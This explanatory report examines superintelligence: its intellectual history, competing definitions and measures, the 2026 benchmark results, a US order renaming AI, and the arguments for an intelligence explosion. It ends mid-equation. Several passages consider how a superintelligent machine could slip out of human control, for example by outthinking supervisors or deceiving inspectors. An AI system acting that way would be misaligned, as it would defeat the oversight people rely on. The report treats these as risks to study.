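# Superintelligence: the idea of an era of machines smarter than people, and the questions it raises about agency and control

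## What does "superintelligence" mean, and where does the idea come from?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical mind or system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all fields. It could in principle be biological, produced for instance by selective breeding or changes to the brain, but nearly everyone who writes on the subject focuses on machines, because biological brains face limits of size and speed that computers do not.

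Discussions of superintelligence often use several related terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, so a superintelligence would be more capable than AGI. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people intend or value. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and many people who worry about superintelligence see it as such a risk. Near-term security means protection against threats from AI that exists now or will exist soon, such as cyberattacks, help with building weapons, fraud, and theft of the models themselves. Experts and governments disagree about whether existential risk or near-term security should come first, partly because people use the word "superintelligence" in several ways.

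### From Good to Bostrom

The worry that machines will take control is nearly as old as the computer. In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes the passage in a timeline of early ideas.

Most later definitions descend from one by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected such a machine to design better ones and set off what he called an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent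 machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

That proviso is odd because Good supposed that the machine itself would supply the method of control, rather than that engineers would work one out before building it. The machine would therefore have to be cooperative before anyone knew how to keep it so. Good gave no reason in that passage to expect this, and alignment research is largely an attempt to find one.

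Good was not pessimistic when he wrote this. His opening sentence was "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." According to an extract published by Gizmodo, people who quote him nearly always leave out both the opening and the proviso. For example, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* ends the famous sentence before the proviso. Good later changed his mind. In a 1998 autobiographical note, reported by the journalist James Barrat, he wrote that he suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

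Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, had drawn the darker conclusion in 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He traced the word "singularity" to a conversation in which the mathematician John von Neumann had talked of technical progress so fast that human affairs, as people knew them, could not continue. Von Neumann was apparently still thinking of ordinary progress, but Vinge considered the arrival of minds greater than human ones essential. Without them, he wrote, the world would only get a glut of technical riches. He thought the human era could end in extinction, but even if people survived, they would no longer be the ones whose decisions shaped events.

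The philosopher Nick Bostrom made "superintelligence" the standard term. His 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His 2002 paper gave "existential risk" its present meaning and listed badly programmed superintelligence as one such risk. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* covers how such a mind might arise, what goals it might have and how people might control it. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book in the journal *Futures* and judged it markedly clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature.

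All three men attached dates to the idea. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good guessed 1978, and he was wrong. His error is rather weak evidence about whether anyone can build what he defined. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and Bostrom argued in 1998 for the first third of the twenty-first century. Neither period has ended yet. Good also wrote that machines might reach a ceiling and turn out to be merely very useful. They would retrieve information, translate languages and write poetry at great speed, though most of the poetry would be uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought it more likely than not that no such ceiling exists.

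### Bostrom's definition, part by part

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Most people in the debate use this definition or a similar one, though each part of it leaves something unspecified.

Bostrom chose the broad word "intellect" to cover a single computer, a network of computers or living tissue, and he took no position on whether it would be conscious. His definition also doesn't mention goals, so a system could meet it but have no goals, or only answer questions. The well-known fears that superintelligent machines will act against people therefore depend on further premises about what those machines would pursue.

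"Cognitive performance" is measured by results. A machine that produces better proofs, battle plans and legal arguments than people do outperforms them at those tasks, whatever happens inside it. Physical skill isn't required, so a machine could be superintelligent without a body.

"Greatly exceeds" rules out a narrow lead, but Bostrom set no number, and for most fields nobody could. Chess ratings can express how far the best program stands above the world champion, but there is no such scale for statesmanship. The definitions also differ on which humans the machine has to beat. Good compared his machine with any man however clever, and Bostrom in 1998 with the best human brains, but by 2014 he wrote simply "humans". Being far ahead of the typical doctor is a fairly low standard. Being far ahead of the best specialist in every branch of medicine is much harder, and being ahead of the whole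 medical profession working together is harder still. The second standard fits Bostrom's earlier wording best. A machine could meet that standard in every field, surpassing each individual person, and still fall short of humanity as a whole, which matters a good deal for judging who would win a conflict.

The phrase "virtually all domains" excludes machines that excel at only one thing, such as playing chess or predicting the shapes of proteins. "Virtually" allows a few exceptions, so a machine that remained worse than people at judging perfume would presumably still qualify. But some exceptions matter more than others. A machine that could not plan over months, or could not tell when somebody was deceiving it, would be much less able to take control of anything, even if it outperformed people in a thousand other fields. High scores on many tests do not show by themselves that the remaining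 gaps are unimportant.

The definition also makes the distance between AGI and superintelligence hard to judge, because machines have uneven strengths. Computers passed people at arithmetic generations ago. Suppose AGI means matching people in every field, including those where machines are weakest. A system that reached that level in its worst fields would probably be far above it in many others, and might then need to improve in only a handful of fields to meet Bostrom's definition.

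### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom distinguished three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organisation across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better. One system can combine these forms, but they would be powerful in different ways.

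Speed is the easiest to work out, because the time that passes outside is the amount of thinking divided by the speed-up. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so a mind that runs 10,000 times faster than a human one does a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. In eight hours it does roughly nine years of nonstop thinking.

Events in the outside world seem slower to this mind by the same factor. A cup that falls from a table takes about 0.4 seconds to reach the floor, which for this mind is a little over an hour. If a human supervisor spends ten minutes reading one of its proposals, the mind has 69 days of its own time to think about other things, including the supervisor. A week-long laboratory experiment takes 192 years of its time. So speed helps enormously with thinking work such as mathematics or programming, and much less with work that depends on cell cultures, building sites or other people's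 replies. Good expected future electronic components to run about a million times as fast as a neuron, so large factors did not seem absurd to him. But faster components don't necessarily speed up thought by the same factor, because a program may need a great many steps to do what a brain does in one.

A collective gets its power from numbers. Ten thousand minds of ordinary speed, working side by side for 53 minutes, do about a year of thinking between them. That equals the fast mind's total, but the collective can use it only if the problem splits into pieces. Checking ten thousand documents splits easily, but the single fast mind keeps its advantage on a proof in which every step depends on the one before. Communication also limits a collective. Good noted that human committees rely on speech, which is slow, and he expected machines to find something better. In 1998 Bostrom denied that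 a company or the scientific community could count as a superintelligence, because they are not intellects and do badly at many things an individual does well, such as holding a conversation. But in 2014 he made collective superintelligence a category of its own, though by his standard anything people had organised so far fell well short.

Quality is the hardest form to describe, because people would have to describe thinking that they cannot do. The usual comparison is with other animals. A chimpanzee could not learn algebra even with more time, and a thousand chimpanzees could not learn it together. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. If it would not, then some gains in intelligence do not come from speed or numbers, and there may be kinds of thinking that are beyond people, as algebra is beyond chimpanzees.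 The comparison shows that such a step has happened once in evolution, but nobody knows whether there is another above the human level. People, with language, writing and mathematics, may already be able to follow any reasoning given enough time.

The three forms would also require different precautions. People could in principle slow down a fast mind by limiting its computing power or making it wait for approval at set points. They could weaken a collective by cutting the links between its members. Neither measure does much about a mind that is better in quality, because people may not understand the proposals they are approving. Bostrom also warned that a superintelligence of any one form could probably develop the technology to create the others, given time, which blurs these differences.

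### One machine, or an era of many

Writers often speak of "a superintelligence" in the singular, as if it would be one machine with one set of aims. Others mean a period in which machines in general are smarter than people, with millions of systems in the hands of companies, governments and private users. Good recognized this difference in his 1962 essay. He argued that it would be economical for machines to communicate so closely that they could act as one, and that it would then be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". He wanted there to be only one eventually, an oracle controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He suggested that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines could meet at a summit conference and decide to join together.

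He meant this as a hopeful prospect, but it seems less hopeful now. If a single machine dominates, control depends on whether its aims are acceptable and, if they are not, whether anyone can correct it. There may be no second attempt, since a machine far ahead of everybody else has no rival to hold it back. On the other hand, only a few people need to act, and they have a definite task, which is to get one system right or refuse to switch it on.

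In an era of many machines, a single bad system matters less because others could detect or oppose it. But nobody could switch them all off. Even if each system does exactly what its owner asks, people as a whole could lose their say if firms and armies that leave decisions to machines outcompete those that wait for a human. Preventing this would require agreements between owners who have reasons to distrust each other. The protection from having many machines also depends on the machines being separate. A million copies of one model share its faults, and if they also share information freely, Good's remark applies and they may be closer to one machine than to a million.

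An era of this kind could also arrive without any single machine that meets Bostrom's definition. One system might be far better than people at law, another at designing chips, and a third at military planning, each useless outside its field. Together, such systems would outperform people in most of what matters.

### "Super Intelligence" in American government since September 2026

On 29 September 2026 the word gained an official American meaning that differs from all of these, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, published by the White House as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents outside statute. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which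 prints the full text, says the purpose is to improve the technology's poor public image. The reason given in the order is that today's systems far exceed what scientists had in mind when they coined the older term. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) had objected six days earlier, while the change was still a proposal, that the new name already referred to hypothetical machines that surpass people.

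For now, the new words mean the same as "artificial intelligence" in an existing federal statute. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, that is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people define, and so influences real or virtual environments. Spam filters and software that suggests the next film both fit that description. Only the vocabulary has changed. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a guide to the order by the law firm Arnold & Porter, finds that the change alters no statute and puts no duties on private parties.

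A second definition may follow. The order gave the President's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to submit draft legislation defining "Super Intelligence" to reflect the advanced capabilities described in the order's opening section. No published draft had been found by 4 December, but the adviser may have met the deadline, since the order does not say whether the proposal will be public, as Arnold & Porter note. Only Congress can change the statutory definition. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. The official meaning is currently far from the older one, and a narrower definition, limited to the most capable systems, would bring them closer.

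The official usage has spread anyway. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops the government's voluntary standards for AI, has announced that it is changing its wording. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported a new body under the director of national intelligence, whose name does not make clear whether it deals with hypothetical machines or with AI in general. In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reported that neither the White House nor the commission immediately gave details, and that a binding rule could face a free-speech challenge.

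Members of Congress who want to outlaw superintelligence use the word in another way. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any AI system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Because a system only has to match humans, the ban would cover what most researchers call AGI. The Act also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, a test of danger that could apply to a machine with large gaps in its abilities. Casar still argues in these terms, and on 30 November he demanded a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

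A call to "regulate superintelligence" could therefore refer to spam filters, AGI or a machine that far surpasses every human expert, depending on who is speaking. From here on, this report uses "superintelligence", as one word, in the last sense, which is Bostrom's. It uses "Super Intelligence" only in the names of American government bodies and documents.

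## Can one machine be smarter than people in general?

Nobody is better than everyone else at everything, and so far no machine has been either. Whether a machine is smarter than people in general therefore depends on which people it is compared with, and on how much being better in one field makes up for being worse in another. Bostrom's definition requires a large lead in virtually all fields, but it doesn't specify the comparison group or how to weigh one field against another.

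### Three yardsticks

The easiest standard for a machine to beat is the best individual, a real person with strengths and weaknesses. Beating the best person in every field is harder, and beating humanity working together is harder still, as the discussion of Bostrom's definition showed.

A machine that did better than 90% of the specialists in every profession would be more capable overall than any individual, because no one has that range. But the top tenth of specialists in each profession would still be better than the machine at their own work.

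How much harder it is to beat humanity as a whole than to beat one person depends on the task. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game against more than 50,000 people who voted on each of their moves. But classifying the finite simple groups, a basic family of objects in algebra, took about a hundred mathematicians several decades, and none of them could have done it alone.

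Writers use all of these yardsticks, often without saying so. Fourie (2026) writes in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that artificial superintelligence typically means AI that surpasses "the sum of human intelligence". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) describes it as AI far beyond the best human minds across virtually all domains, which is a lower standard. Fourie doesn't explain how to add up human intelligence, and the chess game suggests that a group's intelligence isn't simply the sum of its members' intelligence.

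*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tries to make the comparison exact by grading systems by percentile. A "competent" system at least matches the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The paper reserves the name superintelligence for systems that reach the top level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, so the standard is the best person in every field. The grades usefully separate how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can handle, but the paper does not specify the list of tasks.

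*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. It divides cognition into ten abilities, taken from a psychological theory based on human test results, and gives each 10% of the total score. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored a little under 60%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The equal weights are a choice, and they allow a system to score 90% even if it remembers nothing new from one day to the next. The scale also stops at 100%, so it could show that a machine had matched an educated adult but not how far it had surpassed one.

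### Legg and Hutter's formula

In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) proposed an ambitious general measure of intelligence that doesn't mention people. They condensed psychologists' definitions into one sentence, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," and then expressed it mathematically.

In their setup an agent acts, the environment responds with an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The environment can be a game, a puzzle or anything else that a computer program could describe. Its rewards never total more than 1, so the agent's expected total in each environment is a score between 0 and 1. The agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of these scores:

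Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's score in it. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum runs over all computable environments. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 3 bits to describe counts for 1/8 and one that takes 10 bits counts for about a thousandth.

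There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next, an answer that would get no marks on a test. Because the formula gives more weight to simple environments, agents that expect simple patterns score higher.

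The formula gives sensible results in easy cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, scores very low because it plays chess superbly but can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions worked before scores higher. Legg and Hutter could not say how a human would score. They thought people would do well in very simple environments but didn't know how they would do in complex ones, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. So nobody can yet use the formula to compare a machine with people. Nor can anyone calculate it exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a workable substitute and found that building a test from the definition was not straightforward.

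A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language used to write it. Two agents might do equally well everywhere except in two environments. In one coding language, the first environment takes 1 bit and the second 3, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. Another language reverses the lengths, and therefore the weights.

| Agent | Score in first environment | Score in second environment | Total with weights 1/2 and 1/8 | Total with weights 1/8 and 1/2 |
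|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |

In the first language B is more intelligent, and in the second A leads by a wide margin. Neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that the order of agents could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines and simple languages. They had some reason to expect this, because a program in one language will run in another with a translator in front of it, so changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to a program's length. But the weights are powers of two, so a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

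Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, some language puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes. In such a language, a very short program describes a world that gives no further reward once an agent departs from that behaviour, and this world largely determines the score. AIXI, the ideal agent that by definition gets the top score in its own language, scores near the bottom in some others. Leike and Hutter called such languages unnatural, and nobody would choose one in good faith. But nobody has found a principled way to pick the natural one, and the physicist Markus Müller's attempt ended in a proof that his method had no solution.

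Other critics reject the preference for simplicity itself. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. A single 100-bit environment has a weight of about one part in 10³⁰. Running a hospital or negotiating a treaty would surely take far more than 100 bits to describe, so the tasks people have in mind when they talk about superintelligence barely affect the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but argues that Occam's razor is a poor reason for these weights.

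All this seems to damage the idea of a single neutral score more than the idea that one mind can be generally smarter than another. If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment on a list, and better in some, it scores higher whatever the weights are. Economists and decision theorists call this dominance. Weights matter only when each agent is ahead somewhere, as A and B are. Leike and Hutter also proved that dominance never occurs over the full set of computable environments, because for any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that rewards the first and punishes the second. So "generally smarter" makes sense only for a list of tasks that somebody has chosen. People's lists include science, medicine, persuasion, engineering and war, but not bizarre environments that punish sensible behaviour.

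### Skill, or the ability to pick up skills

A different objection is that scores on tasks measure the wrong thing. François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a developer can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough training data or building in the answers. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it knows at the start, how much experience it gets, and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. Suppose a person and a program reach the same standard at a new game, the person after an hour and the program after a thousand years of simulated play. They are equally skilled, but on Chollet's account the person is far more intelligent.

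Legg and Hutter agreed in part, because an agent that learns slowly loses reward while it learns. But they refused to count efficient use of computing power as part of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they wrote, nobody would call it smarter than the human just because its brain was smaller.

Chollet's measure better predicts how a system will handle something new. It's less relevant to whether people would keep control of events, since a machine that plans better than every military staff is just as formidable if it needed a million times more training than a general does. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense could be a poor learner by Chollet's standard, as long as its makers had already trained it on nearly everything. It would then be vulnerable in unexpected situations, where people might keep an advantage.

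### Pinker's objection and Alexander's reply

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks it is wrong to picture intelligence as a scale. In an open letter to Scott Alexander, published in *Quillette* in September 2026, he complained that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity of power, which they extrapolate from animals to people to AI and finally to omniscience. He argued that an intelligent system is a mechanism that handles certain problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had challenged Pinker to a debate and answered the letter soon afterwards.

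Alexander considers it obvious that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and he argues that later models will be more intelligent still and will at some point pass people. He says this doesn't require intelligence to be a mysterious fluid. Abilities tend to rise together in humans, and he cites studies that found similar patterns in rats and primates. He says the same holds for AI, citing work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variance in models' benchmark scores. He also compares intelligence to size. A cruise ship is bigger than a person even though size has many dimensions (a snake is long but not tall, and some people are short but fat). He takes the comparison from a 2017 joke paper, which argued that machines can never be larger than humans because size has so many dimensions.

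Comparing a person with a cruise ship is a good answer to the claim that "generally smarter" is meaningless. The ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier, so we can call it bigger without deciding how much length is worth in width. In the same way, a machine that was better than a person at every kind of thinking would be generally smarter. GPT-6 probably stands in this relation to GPT-2, and perhaps a future machine will to us. The comparison illustrates what being generally smarter would look like, but it isn't evidence that machines will get there.

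The statistical evidence supports Alexander's view less than he suggests. A factor explains most of the differences among language models, which means that a model that is better at one thing is usually better at others. This is not very surprising, because the models have similar designs and learn from similar data. But it is little evidence of how a model's abilities compare with those of a person, whose mind developed differently. A model could be far better than people on average and still be worse at something important.

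Pinker's past predictions weaken his case, but only to a point. In 2022 he debated whether larger language models would come to do all human intellectual work. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (2022) that Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. Later models stopped making many of those blunders. Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026), a Chinese news summary of his letter. Current mistakes have turned out to be a poor guide to permanent limits. Still, a bad forecast about GPT-4 does not refute the view that intelligence consists of many mechanisms.

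His point about observation seems to me the stronger half of his objection, though I'm not certain. An example from Legg and Hutter illustrates the point.

A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for a yes and nothing for a no. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player says yes without hesitation, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A dim player who never spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Reasoning about the first twelve rounds could not have revealed the danger.

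Real problems often can't be solved by reasoning alone. A machine may guess whether a new drug damages the liver of one patient in a thousand, but to find out, somebody has to give the drug to thousands of people and wait. So Pinker is right that a superintelligence would not be omniscient, but Bostrom's definition doesn't require it to be. People face the same limit, and a machine that drew better conclusions from the same evidence and chose better experiments would still outperform them.

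Pinker's objection also applies to some AI executives' language. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter" than humans in every field, as Common Dreams reported. No existing measure gives that number a meaning. Percentiles can't measure how far a machine exceeds the best person. Scores on Legg and Hutter's scale can't exceed 1, so even if people scored only 0.01, a machine could score at most 100 times higher.

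### What the 2026 results show

Machines have advanced most visibly in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems compiled by the research institute Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish strong systems from one another.

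In October, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of computing per question, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI news digest, *AI #189*. These solutions are harder to judge than benchmark answers because there were no known answers to compare them with. OpenAI itself warned that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

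GPT-6 Astra did much worse on ARC-AGI-3, a test that grew out of Chollet's ideas, in which the player must work out what to do in unfamiliar environments. People can solve all of these environments. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions, and the foundation uses the Standard one to compare models from different companies on equal terms.

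On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. This makes it hard to say how capable "the machine" is. An opinion piece in ITWeb, a South African technology publication, asks whether the intelligence people praise lies in the model alone or in the arrangement that makes its performance possible. Whether a deployed system could outdo people depends on the arrangement, and people also do better with notes and instruments. But an arrangement that suits one kind of test may not help elsewhere, so the 99.9% is weaker evidence of general ability than it looks.

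AI systems have lagged further behind in open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. This is only two cases, and more capable models have appeared since July. Still, the results suggest that carrying out research and judging what would make it worthwhile are separate abilities, and that a system can be much better at the first than the second.

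These results support both sides of the argument between Pinker and Alexander. Ability is still uneven, as Pinker says, and a score near 100% in mathematics doesn't guarantee a similar score elsewhere. But the weaker abilities are improving. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was about 0.5% when the test came out in March and above 60% on the Standard harness by September. Alexander accepts that machines are now better than people at some things and worse at others, but he expects the weaker abilities to pass the human level too. Six months of progress on one test is consistent with that prediction, but it can't show that the prediction will hold for every ability.

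### Would there be a date of arrival?

If machines pass people in different fields at different times, superintelligence may have no clear date of arrival. People could agree on every test result and still date it many years apart, because they define it differently. For example, machines might overtake the best person in one more of ten equally important fields each year. Someone who reads "virtually all" as eight fields would date superintelligence to the eighth year, and someone who insists on all ten would date it to the tenth. Someone who takes "greatly exceeds" to mean a large lead would choose a later date, and someone who compares the machine with humanity working together might choose one later still.

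If automated AI research made systems improve very quickly, machines might pass every measure of superintelligence within months, and the differences between the measures would matter little. If progress were slower, competent observers would disagree for a long time about whether superintelligence already existed.

In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, while working with the company's Claude model. Wang then declared that "Superintelligence is arriving", which Common Dreams took as an implicit reaction. The proof was still unverified at the time. If it holds up, it will show that a mathematician and a machine together can do what generations of mathematicians could not, but it won't show whether the machine could have done it alone, or whether it can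 run a company or tell when someone is lying to it.

A government that wanted a rule to take effect before superintelligence arrived would have to name particular abilities and test for them, rather than wait for a date. It might reasonably care about some abilities, such as deceiving inspectors or breaking into computer networks, long before machines surpassed people in virtually every field.

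## How could machines come to surpass people, and how fast?

Machines might surpass people through ordinary engineering, as human researchers improve them year after year. They might also surpass people through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating rate. Both routes could lead to similar machines, but an explosion would leave people much less time to notice and respond. Whether an explosion would happen depends mostly on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last.

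### Good's argument

Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion runs roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would be better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it could design a machine better than itself.
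5. The new machine could do the same, and so could each one after it.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the fourth step, which Good had left unstated. The argument implies only that each machine is better than the last, and the improvement could be large or tiny.

Good's five steps hold whether the gains from one machine to the next stay constant or shrink. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain, which takes about half a century if a generation lasts a year and less than a year if it lasts a week. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every machine is still more intelligent than the one before it, but none gets more than about 21% above the starting point.

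During a discussion at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience applied the intelligence explosion argument to teaching. A superteacher would be better than any existing teacher at everything teachers do, including training teachers, so superteachers would train even better ones, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers retold this in his reply to 26 commentaries on his paper *The Singularity*. He suggested that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the pupils' brains probably sets a limit anyway. AI designers can change the machine's equivalent of the brain, which removes that limit but doesn't show that the gains would stay large.

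### Chalmers's version and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is his term for superintelligence, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
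3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go ahead.

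Chalmers defended the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades, but he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at over half.

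The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Programmers can usually improve a program, and they can give a learning system a better algorithm or more to learn from. But making a brain simulation more accurate wouldn't make it smarter than the brain it copies. Chalmers thought simulated brains would still help researchers find a method they could extend to build smarter machines.

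The third premise, which produces the explosion, rests on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. A machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designer must be able to design successors that are 10% more intelligent than those its designer could produce. The thesis would need to hold for only a hundred steps or so, if that were enough to reach superintelligence.

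Chalmers also showed that the argument works without a single quantity called intelligence, which is hard to define. It needs only an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, since better programmers can write programs that program even better. Other abilities would then improve to the extent that they correlate with programming ability. He found this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. An explosion could therefore be uneven, with machines far better than people at writing software but only slightly better, or even worse, at judging whom to trust.

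His argument for the proportionality thesis was brief. He pointed out that relatively small differences in design ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. For example, Turing helped create the computer, while an average person of his time created nothing of comparable importance.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this example is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high after many rounds of improvement. He adds that the example conflates intelligence with the ability to design machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have done his work, and it is odd to describe the gap between Turing and an average person as small. It is also not obvious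 that the machines Turing designed could design anything themselves.

These criticisms succeed against the example and leave the thesis unsupported, but they do not show that it is false. Chalmers himself had listed diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, and in his later reply he expressed "mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. The AI researcher Drew McDermott came close when he objected that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument counts only gains above a fixed minimum size. That answers the logical objection, but whether machines would keep making gains of that size is still in dispute.

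Chalmers thought that if anything prevented an intelligence explosion, it would most likely be motivation. People might choose not to build such machines, or governments might forbid them. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the American government would not try to stop their development, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build them first.

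### Bostrom's equation

In his 2014 book, Bostrom put the question of speed into an equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = design effort ÷ recalcitrance

Design effort, which Bostrom called optimization power, is the amount of work, weighted by quality, that people and the system itself put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit. Growth can therefore speed up because more effort goes in, because each gain takes less effort, or both.

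One example shows how much depends on recalcitrance. Let I be the system's intelligence, with I = 1 at the point where the system contributes as much design effort as all the people working on it. Human effort stays fixed at 1 and the system's own effort equals I, so the total is 1 + I. The rate of improvement is then

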